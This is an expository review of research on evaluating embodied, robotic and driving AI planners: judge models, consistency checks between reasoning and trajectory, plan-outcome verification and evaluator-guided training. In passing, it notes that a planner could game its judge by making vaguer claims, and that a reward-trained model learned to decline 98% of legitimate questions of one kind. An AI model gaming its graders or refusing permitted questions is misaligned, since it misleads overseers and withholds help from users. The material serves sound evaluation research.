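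Pradeep and Sreekala (2025), in *Evaluator-Guided LLM Distillation for Embodied Agent Decision-Making*, describe how the winning team, AxisTilted2, used the benchmark's evaluator to make its training data. A language model drafted an answer, the evaluator returned a log of the errors, and the model tried again, up to eight times. The team then trained smaller models on the corrected answers. One of these, with only 0.6 billion parameters, reached 98% on BEHAVIOR's action sequences.

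SingaX did no training. It had GPT-5 turn the error logs into general rules for the prompt, such as "If CLOSED: OPEN before interacting". It then collected answers from three families of models and had another model choose the best.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the leading models don't lack general knowledge. People say "put the milk in the fridge" without mentioning the door, but a simulator requires a step for opening it. The conclusion fits the results for o1-preview, which left out steps that it could supply in another format. The teams found that explicit rules and checklists in the prompt greatly reduced missing steps, although a warning about closed containers had not been enough for 2024 models.

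The same conclusion makes high scores harder to interpret. If a model improves from 59% to 97% by learning what the evaluator requires, the 97% shows that it knows what to write for this simulator. The hidden tasks were new, so the winning models had not memorised the answers, but they had practised with the same rules. Testing whether they understand why a closed door matters would require an environment with different rules.

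### Planning errors hidden by format errors

Planning can't be judged from output that the parser can't read. Demirhan and Zadrozny (2026), in *LLM-Based Control for Simulated Physical Reasoning*, studied this problem in their own entry to the competition, which came 18th of 50 on the public leaderboard. When an output was not valid JSON or lacked a field, their system repeated the request and asked the model to correct the structure. It did not fix wrong object names or forbidden actions. Their scores are therefore based on the model's first well-formed answer, which may not be its first answer. Malformed output was most common where the answers were long and nested, as they are for subgoals.

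With format repaired in this way, GPT-4.1 scored 49% on subgoals and 75% on actions in BEHAVIOR, so the gap between the two tests doesn't depend on broken JSON. In VirtualHome, GPT-4.1-mini scored 61.8% on subgoals and 68.9% on actions, so action scores were higher in both simulators in this study. Demirhan and Zadrozny attribute the differences between the simulators to the environments, but they used a different model in each, so their results can't separate the environment's effect from the model's.

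Demirhan and Zadrozny also describe task success as a match with a reference plan, but the benchmark defines it as reaching the goal. In VirtualHome, 79.5% of the subgoal plans ran and 61.8% succeeded. The 17.7-point difference consists of plans that ran without reaching the goal, although they take it as a sign of plans that look acceptable but can't run.

Format errors are not always easy to distinguish from planning errors. When GPT-4o planned how to make coffee in VirtualHome, it tended to include the action "pour", which is a sensible step but is not in the vocabulary for subgoals, so the benchmark records it as a hallucination. The prompts that Xu and colleagues printed do allow "pour" when the model writes actions.

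Xu and colleagues tried to remove such errors by voting. Their method takes five answers from the same model, discards those that break the format, groups answers that mean the same thing and returns the most common one. They tested it on two models with seven billion parameters, in VirtualHome only:

| Task success | openPangu-7B, one answer | openPangu-7B, with voting | Qwen2.5-7B, one answer | Qwen2.5-7B, with voting |
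|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals | 40.6% | 73.3% | 58.0% | 63.0% |
| Actions | 14.4% | 32.6% | 32.5% | 35.7% |

The paper credits openPangu with superior hierarchical planning, but this holds only with voting, since Qwen was 17 points ahead without it. The vote's share of the gain is also uncertain, because Xu and colleagues say their method leaves the prompts unchanged but elsewhere attribute the improvement to voting together with structured prompts.

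Their error breakdown covers only openPangu's action sequences, not Qwen's or any subgoals. Parsing errors fell from 8.9% to 0.7% and hallucinations from 12.5% to 5.9%, while missing steps rose from 51.8% to 58.5%. The rise doesn't mean that voting made the planning worse, because a sequence that fails to parse can't be run and tested for missing steps. Once the format is right, running the sequence may reveal a step that was missing all along.

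Among openPangu's plans that ran, the share that reached the goal rose from 69% to 88%. Better formatting alone would not obviously explain that rise, so the vote or the new prompts probably also led to better plans. For Qwen, the share stayed at about 82%, and its five-point gain in success rate came from more plans running.

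## Judging free-text reasoning step by step

A search program can test the plan `holding(key) then open(door)` because each symbol has a fixed meaning, but it can't test a free-text sentence such as "I am slowing down because the cyclist ahead may swerve". Driving models write such sentences, and evaluators who want to score thousands of them usually use a judge model, which grades another model's text or behaviour. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) divided a driving model's output into stages and had a judge decide whether the stages were consistent with each other. They trained a small critic, Pinocchio, on the judge's verdicts and used it to reward a planner for consistent reasoning.

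### Five checks on one chain

Their planner receives a camera image and writes four things in a fixed order. It describes the scene, justifies its next move, names a manoeuvre from a closed list and produces a trajectory of 24 points covering the next six seconds. The manoeuvre has one part for speed, such as "yield", and one for steering, such as "lane keeping". If $o$ is the observation, $z_1$ the scene description, $z_2$ the justification, $z_3$ the manoeuvre and $a$ the trajectory, the chain is

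$$o \rightarrow z_1 \rightarrow z_2 \rightarrow z_3 \rightarrow a.$$

Suppose the image shows a pedestrian stepping onto a crossing while the traffic light is green. These are the five checks, with an invented failure for each:

| Check | What it compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image and scene description | The description says the crossing is empty |
| 2 | Scene description and justification | The justification cites a red light |
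| 3 | Justification and manoeuvre | The justification is to stop for the pedestrian, but the manoeuvre is to hold speed |
| 4 | Manoeuvre and trajectory | The manoeuvre is "yield", but the car speeds up |
| 5 | Justification and trajectory | The justification promises a full stop, but the car only slows a little |

The first four checks follow the chain. The fifth skips the label and compares the justification directly with the trajectory, because a loose label can hide a mismatch between them. For example, "yield" covers both slowing and stopping, so it fits a justification that describes a full stop and a trajectory that barely slows, even though the two are inconsistent.

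Each check $R$ returns 1 or 0, and a trace $\tau$ passes only if all five return 1:

$$\mathcal{F}(\tau) = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v).$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the verdicts, but its instructions for the second check differ from this design. They are to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the scene description. A trace can therefore pass when its justification mentions the pedestrian and its description leaves her out, even though the justification does not follow from the description.

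The instructions are also lenient towards vague text. A justification such as "the car proceeds with care" makes no definite claim about the car's movement, and the prompt tells Gemini to pass it on the fifth check. On the third check, Gemini should fail a justification only if it explicitly contradicts the manoeuvre. A planner could therefore raise its score by making fewer definite claims.

Gemini also does not have to judge whether the object named in the justification matters. *CausalDriveBench* gives the example of a car that drives on under a green light, with a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked vehicle on the shoulder. The light is the reason the car proceeds, the pedestrian would matter if she stepped out, and the parked vehicle is irrelevant. A planner that cited the parked vehicle as its reason could still pass the second check, because the vehicle is really there. The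 best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the benchmark's causal questions correctly, and four did worse than chance.

### Why a pass does not prove faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues use a strict definition of faithfulness, in which each stage determines the next and the image affects the trajectory only through these stages. If someone overwrote "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car's path would have to turn right. They argue that a faithful planner would pass all five checks under a perfect judge, since it derives each stage from the one before. Passing is therefore necessary for faithfulness in this sense.

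It is not sufficient, because the planner still has the image when it produces the trajectory:

$$a \sim \pi(a \mid z_1, z_2, z_3, o).$$

Like the shortcut model at the locked door, the agent could pass without using its text to choose its path, because the text and the path both suit the scene.

Even the proof that passing is necessary assumes that each stage correctly interprets the one before it. The agent that mixes up left and right would fail the fourth check, although it acts on its text. A planner that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes this down, and brakes because of what it wrote would fail the first check, although its text gives the true reason for braking. A failed check may therefore point to poor vision or poor control, and the separate rates help a developer tell these apart. The score measures consistency, although Foutter and colleagues call it a behavioural measure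 of faithfulness.

### What people found in Alpamayo's reasoning

Before building the critic, Foutter and colleagues examined NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models by hand. They compared two versions on 200 driving scenes, one that had only supervised training and one that had also gone through reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the reasoning had changed in substance and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers then calculated which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

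If the path depended on the reasoning, the path should have improved mainly where the reasoning did. This was partly true for sideways position, where the gains were most reliable when the annotator preferred the newer reasoning. But the newer model also did better in scenes where neither version's reasoning fitted the scene or where the annotator preferred the older reasoning. When the two versions' reasoning was similar, the gains for distance along the road were about the same whether or not the reasoning fitted the scene.

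Foutter and colleagues call the connection inconclusive, which seems right. The 200 scenes fall into six groups, so some comparisons rest on few cases, and a path can improve because of something the text gets right even if the text is wrong about something else. The study also can't show what happens when training rewards the trajectory alone. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a reinforcement stage that already rewards reasoning quality as graded by a model, agreement between reasoning and action, and trajectory quality. If the newer version went through the same stage, its reasoning and driving remained loosely connected even though the reward covered both.

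Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, provide a second set of human labels. They collected 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 and first judged the reasoning without looking at the trajectory. They rejected the reasoning in 50 outputs, 43 of which made a claim about the scene that the images didn't support. In 26 of the remaining 100, the trajectory did not match the stated manoeuvre. That left 74 of the 150 outputs, just under half, with both sound reasoning and a matching trajectory.

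The reasoning was sound more often in routine driving than in decisions about space. It was sound in 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle but in only 16 of 42 lane changes. Mismatched trajectories were also unsafe more often (7 of 26) than matching ones (2 of 74). Yu, Feng and Elbaum chose their scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic. The model they tested also now has a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super.

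### Replacing the human reader

Human readers can't grade tens of thousands of traces, so Foutter and colleagues tested whether Gemini could stand in for them. Four people and Gemini each applied the five checks to the same 100 traces. One measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance would produce. A value of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

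| Check | Gemini matches the human majority | κ, Gemini and majority | Mean κ, two people | Mean κ, Gemini and one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 87% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

On four of the checks, Gemini agreed with individual human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. The exception was the second check, where it agreed with three of the four annotators less than any two of them agreed with each other. The annotators found the first check hard. One annotator's kappa with the others was about 0.27, while the other three had kappas of 0.64 to 0.73 with one another.

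The percentages leave out the 5 to 10 traces per check on which the four people split two against two, which include some of the hardest cases. They also describe single checks, whereas the main results use the verdict on the whole trace. If Gemini's mistakes on the five checks were independent, all five of its verdicts would match the majority on only about 56% of traces. Its verdict on a whole trace should be right more often than that, though the validation doesn't measure how much more often. Mistakes tend to fall on the same traces, and one wrong verdict doesn't change the result when the trace has rightly failed another check.

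The 100 traces also came from a pool in which about half the examples contained a deliberate mistake. A justification copied from a different drive is probably easier to catch than an error by a planner that has learned to satisfy a critic.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the information it receives. In one case that Yu, Feng and Elbaum describe, Alpamayo wrote that it would nudge left, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But because the road bent to the right, the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the direction in which the car was pointing. Without information about the lane, the trajectory seems to contradict the stated plan.

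They tested four judges with and without such lane measurements. The measurements raised the judges' F1 scores from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of mismatches found. A judge with four billion parameters scored 0.71 with the measurements, compared with 0.61 for Claude Opus 5.5 without them. As Pinocchio's teacher, Gemini receives the camera image, an overhead plot of the path and a speed chart. It receives no lane map, only a warning that a path on a curved road can move sideways while staying in its lane.

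Simpler measures can also count mismatches between reasoning and action that aren't real. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found that Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side it had named in only 71 of 155 scenes. They judged the side by the path's end point, without using lane geometry, so a bend in the road may explain the apparent mismatch in some of the other 84 scenes.

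### Training a planner to pass

The planner was first trained on reasoning that Gemini had written for recorded human drives. Gemini had access to the car's future path while writing and was instructed not to mention it. Qwen3-VL also had access to future information when it annotated HALO's robot data.

For the critic, Foutter and colleagues assembled 40,000 examples in four equal parts: Gemini's reasoning for human drives, the planner's own outputs, traces with one field swapped in from another drive, and traces into which Gemini had inserted a contradiction. They had Gemini judge every example and trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict its judgments. On 250 new examples, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, measured against Gemini's judgments rather than people's, was 87%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent cases. It was lowest on the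 second check, at 78%.

During reinforcement learning, the planner produced 16 answers for each scene and received a reward for each:

$$r = -\text{ADE} + \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log c_e + r_{\text{format}}.$$

ADE is the average distance between the planned points and the human driver's path, $c_e$ is Pinocchio's probability that check $e$ holds, and the last term rewards output in the right format. Because of the logarithms, a very low probability on a single check sharply reduces the reward. A trace with a probability of 90% on all five checks loses about 0.5, while a trace with 99% on four checks and 1% on the fifth loses about 4.6.

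Foutter and colleagues compared several rewards, starting each time from the same supervised model. In one version, an untrained judge with four billion parameters gave each output a score from 0 to 5 for its agreement with the reference reasoning and path. Gemini then graded the planners on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States:

| Training | All five checks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | ADE |
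|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 27.7% | 48.0% | 68.5% | 95.1% | 60.1% | 43.2% | 6.12 |
| Reward for trajectory | 43.4% | 51.7% | 72.7% | 95.5% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 4.17 |
| Reward from untrained judge | 57.5% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 97.4% | 78.3% | 64.8% | 4.28 |
| Reward for trajectory, with Pinocchio | 61.4% | 69.2% | 86.4% | 97.3% | 82.5% | 71.1% | 4.32 |

The second row shows why higher consistency doesn't have to mean greater faithfulness. Rewarding only the trajectory raised the overall rate by almost 16 points. The gains came mostly from the two checks that involve the trajectory, while the accuracy of the scene descriptions hardly changed. This is probably because the planner learned to drive more like a person, and a sensible path more often matches a sensible sentence, whether or not it depends on that sentence.

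Pinocchio added another 18 points. The trajectory error was 3.7% higher than with the trajectory reward alone, and 3.0% higher on a separate set of American scenes, although the paper reports an increase of about 5%. An untrained judge with access to the reference answer added 14 points rather than 18, with a slightly smaller error. It did better than Pinocchio on the two checks that involve the scene and worse on the two that involve the path.

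Two other rewards more directly targeted whether the planner relies on its text. One rewarded the planner when its reasoning made it more confident of its own trajectory. The other rewarded it when its own reasoning supported that trajectory better than reasoning for a different manoeuvre did. Full-trace consistency fell to 25.0% with the first and was 43.9% with the second, about the same as with the trajectory reward alone. The rewards may have failed to make the planner rely on its text, or they may have succeeded without the checks detecting it. We can't tell from the grades, because Gemini compares finished outputs and nobody edits the text to see whether the path changes with it. When Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four other driving models, the paths changed far less than when they blanked the cameras.

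### Failures that come together

If the five checks were independent, the last planner's chance of passing them all would be

$$0.692 \times 0.864 \times 0.973 \times 0.825 \times 0.711 \approx 0.34.$$

The actual rate is 61.4%, so the failures must cluster in the same traces. This is fairly close to the maximum possible rate of 69.2%, which is the rate for the hardest check. For the supervised planner, the product is only about 8%, while the actual rate is 27.7%.

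Some of the clustering comes from the design of the checks. Three checks use the justification and two use the trajectory, so a strange trajectory tends to fail both the fourth and fifth checks. Because Gemini compares the justification with the image, a car mentioned in both texts but absent from the image fails the first and second checks. Gemini also returns all five verdicts in a single answer, so if it misreads the image, several verdicts may be wrong together. Difficult scenes presumably cause the rest of the clustering.

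The overall rate therefore doesn't count five separate kinds of failure. With Pinocchio's reward, 38.6% of traces fail, and 30.8% fail the first check, so about four out of five failed traces contain an inaccurate scene description. Better vision might help this planner more than better logic. With the untrained judge's reward, the most common failure is on the fifth check, so the developer should look first at the link between justification and path.

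### Hazards painted into the picture

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether consistent reasoning helps when something unusual happens. They took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini add a hazard to the camera image, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each planner's outputs for the original and edited images. It gave separate scores, with only full marks counting as success, for whether the text identified the hazard and described a suitable response, whether the path was a suitable response, and whether the text and path were consistent with each other and with the hazard.

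| Planner | Text | Path | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for trajectory, with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Reward from untrained judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Reward for trajectory | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper describes 7.6% against 4.6% as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo. These are five scenes out of 66 and three out of 65, and a difference of two scenes could easily be chance. The evidence for the path score is a little better, with 21 successes against 10 for Alpamayo. But the planner with the plain trajectory reward had 16, so it is unclear how much of that improvement came from Pinocchio.

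The first row also contains evidence that the path doesn't depend strictly on the text. The planner's path was a suitable reaction to the hazard in 21 scenes, but its text fully identified the hazard in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the path suited a hazard that the text had missed or described poorly. Either the planner used the image directly to produce the path, or it slowed down because the edited image was unfamiliar and Gemini counted this as a reaction.

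### One judge in every role

Gemini wrote the reasoning used to train the planner, labelled the examples used to train Pinocchio, and graded the results. It also painted the hazards and judged the responses to them. If Gemini consistently misses some kind of error, Pinocchio will probably learn to miss it too, the planner will be rewarded for reasoning that contains it, and the final grades won't reveal it.

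Related work suggests that this risk is real. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3 and had the same three models judge the results. In two of the three pairings, each judge clearly favoured the model trained on its own text, but the pairing of GPT-4o with Llama showed almost no such effect. This bias can't easily explain the differences between Foutter and colleagues' own planners, which were all initially trained on Gemini's text. It could affect the comparison with Alpamayo, which wasn't.

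Reinforcement learning can also pass a judge's errors on to the model being trained. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models on a judge's scores to answer factual questions or decline. The trained model memorised the judge's mistakes about single answers without extending them to new questions, but mistakes about a whole category did spread. One judge rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the model trained on its scores then declined 98% of new questions of that kind. The overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss. A driving judge that regularly mistook bends for lane changes, or accepted vague justifications, would also be making a mistake about a whole category.

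Regrading with a different judge is a partial remedy. *How2Everything* (2026) trained three models to write practical instructions, and their scores rose by 10 to 13 points under the judge that had supplied the reward, but by 7 to 11 points under GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Autorubric* (2026), the gain also shrank under a judge from another company, though that test used newly generated answers, so the judge may not be the only cause. Foutter and colleagues report no such regrading. By analogy, much of Pinocchio's 18-point gain would probably remain under a different judge, but its 4-point lead over the untrained judge is small and might be reversed.

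### When the judge has no answer to compare with

Task success avoids this circularity because the simulator, unlike the judge, doesn't evaluate the text. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to choose actions for household agents. In its system, VeGAS, the agent proposes 16 actions at each step, each with its reasoning. The judge assesses every proposal five times, writing an explanation before it answers yes or no, and the agent takes the action with the most yes votes.

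| Success rate | LangR | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 65% | 44% |
| With untrained judge | 64% | 44% |
| With trained judge | 71% | 49% |

The untrained judge made no real difference on either set of tasks, even though ten proposals included at least one correct action 89% of the time, as estimated by another model, OpenAI's o3. To train the judge, Singhi and colleagues used o3 to add realistic mistakes to successful runs, such as trying to pick up a tennis racket before finding it, and to explain what was wrong. The trained judge also helped agents it had never worked with, raising the success rate of one with 72 billion parameters from 30% to 38%.

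The untrained judges had only three or four billion parameters, so their failure is weak evidence about a model like Gemini. But size can't fully explain the failure, because the untrained judge that rewarded Foutter and colleagues' planner was just as small and worked well. That judge only had to compare the planner's output with the reference reasoning and the human driver's path, whereas the judge in VeGAS had to assess on its own whether an action was a good idea.

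Singhi and colleagues also trained a judge that read the agent's text without seeing the image. It did equally well on LangR, at 71%, and almost as well on EB-ALFRED, at 47.5%. They suggest that the agent's reasoning already describes the room, and that these tasks rarely depend on fine visual detail. A judge that relies on such a description has no independent way to check it. Inaccurate descriptions were the most common failure of the planner that Pinocchio trained.

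## Checking whether the robot carries out its stated plan

The judge in VeGAS rated proposed actions without seeing their outcomes. In SEAL, the method presented in *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot model writes a plan, a simulator tries several ways of carrying it out, and a judge model, by contrast, sees how each attempt ended. The robot then executes an attempt whose outcome matches the plan.

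### The soup and the cream cheese

SEAL builds on π0, a VLA that Wu and colleagues trained to alternate between text and movement. Each time the model writes, it lists all the steps of the task, those it has completed and the one it needs to do now. It then produces movements until it outputs a marker to start writing again. For training, Gemini 2.5 Pro split recordings of successful runs into steps. The training text was therefore written after the runs, as it was for HALO, but people checked it for SEAL.

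Suppose the instruction is to put the alphabet soup and the butter in the basket. In training, the model has seen each item go into the basket, but never the two as a pair. It correctly writes that it now needs to pick up the soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese.

SEAL tries to prevent this in four steps:

1. The model produces ten movement sequences for the same written step. They differ because the model generates its movements partly at random.
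2. Each sequence runs in its own copy of the simulator until the model is ready to write again.
3. GPT-4o receives an image from the start of the task, images of the simulated end state and the written step. It judges whether the robot has achieved the step.
4. The robot executes the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

A sequence that ends with the cream cheese in the gripper should fail this test, and one that ends with the soup should pass.

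### The gap between plan and outcome

Wu and colleagues define the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as the misalignment between a written plan and the physical outcome of the actions that follow it. (In the terms used so far, this is a lack of consistency, not of faithfulness.) Let $\ell$ be the written step and $o_{t:t+H}$ the observations during the movement. The reward $R_{\text{align}}$ measures whether these observations satisfy the step, and the aim is to minimise

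$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{align}}(o_{t:t+H}, \ell)\right].$$

The expectation averages over the movements the model might produce and the ways the world might respond. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minimising this loss maximises the probability that the robot does what the sentence describes.

Ordinary training has a different aim. With $g$ for the instruction and $a$ for the movements, it minimises

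$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = -\sum_{t'} \log \pi(a_{t'} \mid o_{t'}, \ell, g),$$

which favours movements like those in the recordings. Nothing in this formula refers to the outcome. A gripper that closes two centimetres to the left of the can has moved almost exactly like the one in the recording, but it comes back empty.

SEAL selects among the movements that the model already produces, without retraining it on the alignment loss. This selection gives the text a new influence, because even if π0 ignored its own plan, a different plan would lead GPT-4o to approve a different movement. But SEAL never checks whether the plan is right, so it also makes the robot carry out wrong plans more reliably.

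### Results in simulation

Wu and colleagues extended the LIBERO tasks with new wording, new scenes and new combinations of familiar objects. They compared SEAL with π0 without written plans, with the same planning model without the check, and with V-GPS, which also samples ten candidates but chooses by a learned score that takes no account of the robot's plan. These are the success rates after training on the largest dataset, with 50 trials per task:

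| Tasks | π0 | V-GPS | Written plan, no check | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks seen in training | 85% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 81% | 91% |
| Objects added or replaced | 84% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 28% | 23% | 25% | 45% |
| Thirteen new combinations | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |

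(The paper's task-by-task results give an average of 91% rather than 89% for the unchecked plan in the first row, which would reduce SEAL's gain there from eight points to about six.)

On the new combinations, the check added 15 points, less than the 22-point gap between π0 and the model with written plans. The check also helps only if the model sometimes gets the movement right. When Wu and colleagues trained on only ten tasks, SEAL scored 16% on two new combinations and the unchecked model scored 18%. For soup and butter, SEAL lowered the success rate from 2% to 0% with the smallest dataset and raised it from 42% to 60% with the largest.

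Two combinations involving milk stayed near zero even with the largest dataset, rising only from 2% to 4% and from 0% to 4% with ten attempts at each step. The extra attempts should have helped far more if the robot had merely been unlucky. Most likely the model almost never produced the right movement, although a wrong plan or a mistaken judge could have the same effect.

The model trained on only ten tasks produced correct plan text for those tasks 100% of the time, and Wu and colleagues attribute most of its failures to execution. This supports their view that control is harder to learn than planning, but the evidence is narrow. Its training data included plans for these same tasks, and it succeeded in 92% of runs without any check, so the claim is based on only about 40 failures.

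It is also unclear how much the check depends on the written plan. None of the baselines has GPT-4o compare the outcomes with the original instruction instead of the plan. That comparison might catch many of the same errors, since the instruction doesn't call for putting cream cheese in the basket either.

### What SEAL needs

Wu and colleagues tested SEAL only in simulation. The same simulator predicted the outcomes and ran the tests, so the predictions were essentially perfect. After GPT-4o approved a sequence, the system set all ten copies to the end state of that sequence. In effect, the robot had up to ten tries at each step and could undo the bad ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that a real robot could use a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, but errors in either would let some bad movements through.

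The judge also has to be reliable. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was holding an object, and it did worse when objects hid one another. It saw only the start and the end, so it could miss damage along the way.

Finally, the check takes time. Sampling ten sequences instead of one raised the average computing time per movement step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. Some delays were much longer than this average, because each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds. A real robot would have to wait for at least one answer before carrying out each part of its plan.

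A robot that checks its work afterwards does not need a simulator. *LADDER* (2026) tested systems that split an instruction into subgoals, let the robot attempt one, inspect a camera image and retry if the attempt failed. When the learned policy received the whole instruction at once, it completed tasks with several subgoals in 1.2% of trials on one real robot and 5.6% on another. With subgoals and supervision, success rose to between 31% and 58%. Some of that gain comes from splitting the instruction rather than from checking. Retrying also works only if the failed attempt did no lasting harm.

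### Three causes of a mismatch

When the plan says "pick up the soup" and the gripper comes up empty, GPT-4o's verdict is the same whether the can slipped, the arm went for something else or somebody had already taken the soup away. A developer needs to know which of these happened:

| Cause | What an observer would see | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of motor skill | The arm goes to the soup but misses or drops it | Better control, or another attempt |
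| Pursuit of a different subgoal | The arm goes to the cream cheese and lifts it | Clearer wording, or a stronger link between text and movement |
| Outdated plan | The soup had gone before the arm moved | A new look at the scene and a new plan |

An evaluator can distinguish poor skill from a wrong target by recording where the gripper goes. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2025) measured how often the gripper came close to the correct object, how often it grasped that object and how often the robot completed the task. The models tested wrote no plans, so the paper compared their movements with the instruction. In simple scenes, a version of π0 reached the correct object in 99% of runs, grasped it in 78% and finished the task in 48%. Almost all the failures came after the gripper had reached the correct object. When the instruction described the object indirectly and the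 scene contained a distracting one, the three figures fell to 39%, 17% and 11%, so most runs failed before the gripper got near the correct object.

The 99% came from an easy test. The simple scenes contained only the object to move and the place to put it, and the robot counted as having the right intention if its gripper passed near the correct object at any moment. In some tasks, Fang and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the robot moved a wrong object. Such errors rose sharply when they asked for the "rabbit's favorite vegetables" and put a toy bunny next to the carrot, although the phrase or the bunny alone had caused almost none.

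Even when a robot clearly moves towards the wrong object, the movement doesn't show why. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes a planner that kept writing "grasp the screw" while the VLA kept grasping a different object. The VLA apparently couldn't match the word "screw" to the right object. The paper suggests that "move up and left" would probably have worked. Success with that command would rule out a lack of motor skill and suggest that the word caused the failure. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which uses visible evidence to label robot failures as planning or execution errors, likewise warns that its labels don't establish internal causes.

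Another test is to give the robot subgoals that are known to be good. *Mind the Gap* (2026) did this in a simulated pushing task, replacing a model's subgoals, which were internal numerical states, with states from successful recordings. The low-level controller then succeeded in 73% of runs, so the paper attributes the failures more to the subgoals than to the control. *LADDER*'s results suggest the opposite for its learned robot policies. Vision-language models split instructions into subgoals correctly up to 93% of the time, but the best systems that passed these subgoals to a learned policy completed only 21 to 23% of the longer tasks in simulation.

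### Recognising an outdated plan

An outdated plan is easiest to recognise before the robot moves, because clumsy movement or a wrong target can't yet have caused the problem. *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (Cuzzocrea, Iannotti and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a real two-armed robot. For each stage of a plan, the system lists what must be true before the stage starts and what should be true afterwards. If a starting condition is false, the robot makes a new plan.

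If the robot acts but doesn't produce the expected result, the system compares the scene before and after the action. It repeats the stage if there was partial progress. If the failure seems to come from a detail, such as which arm the robot used or which side it grasped from, the system changes that detail. It replans if the stage no longer fits the scene or the evidence is unclear.

Cuzzocrea and colleagues compared this with a system that replanned after every failure, running each scenario 20 times. After a failed grasp of a bottle, their system usually tried again, which took an average of 1.1 model queries per recovery instead of 3. Both systems succeeded in 90% of the bottle runs. After a failed push, their system succeeded in 95% of runs and the other in 85%, a difference of only two runs. Diagnosing the cause clearly saved queries, but the evidence that it also prevented failures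 is weak.

A plan can also be wrong from the start. In *STeP* (2026), a robot had to close a drawer, but a ketchup bottle blocked it. A yes-or-no check would show only that the drawer was still open. The robot's record also showed that the drawer had stopped at a fixed position, which suggests an obstacle rather than a weak push. The system succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with this record and in 4 of 20 without it.

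*ProAct-VLM* (2026) points out that checks before and after an action often miss changes during it. SEAL's experiments barely test this problem, because nothing in the simulated scenes moves unless the robot moves it. The robot can still make its own plan outdated, for example by dropping the soup and then listing the soup as done. Keeping such a list accurate seems harder than writing the plan. In *LADDER*, the models that split instructions with up to 93% accuracy reached at most 71% when tracking the state of the scene.

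### When the text is wrong and the movement is right

SEAL treats the written step as correct and looks for a matching movement, but sometimes the text itself needs fixing. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a robot model that writes new reasoning before every ten movement steps. Whenever the text mentioned grasping or releasing, they measured how the fingers moved next. The fingers moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, they moved by no more than two millimetres.

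These figures look very poor for a robot that completed 79% of its tasks, probably in part because of how they were measured. Karnik and colleagues searched for keywords, so a robot that writes "grasp the pot" while its arm is still moving toward it counts as not following its intent. But the text was also often false, since only 69% of its claims about what the gripper was holding were correct.

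Karnik and colleagues then used a second model to steer the wording towards correct statements. The accuracy of the claims about the gripper rose to 90%, and the fingers followed the stated intent in 14.0% of cases, more often than before. The mismatch shrank mainly because the text had improved, while task success stayed at about 78%.

### The knowing-doing gap

Language models can also fail to act on correct reasoning in tasks that require no physical skill. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein et al., 2025) studied this "knowing-doing gap" with Gemma 2 27B, a model from 2024. The model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as it could from several coloured buttons, each of which gave random rewards with an unknown average. It had to balance pressing the best button so far against trying the others.

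Schmied and colleagues told the model to use a standard rule for this. In their worked examples, the score of button $a$ is

$$\text{score}(a) = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_a}},$$

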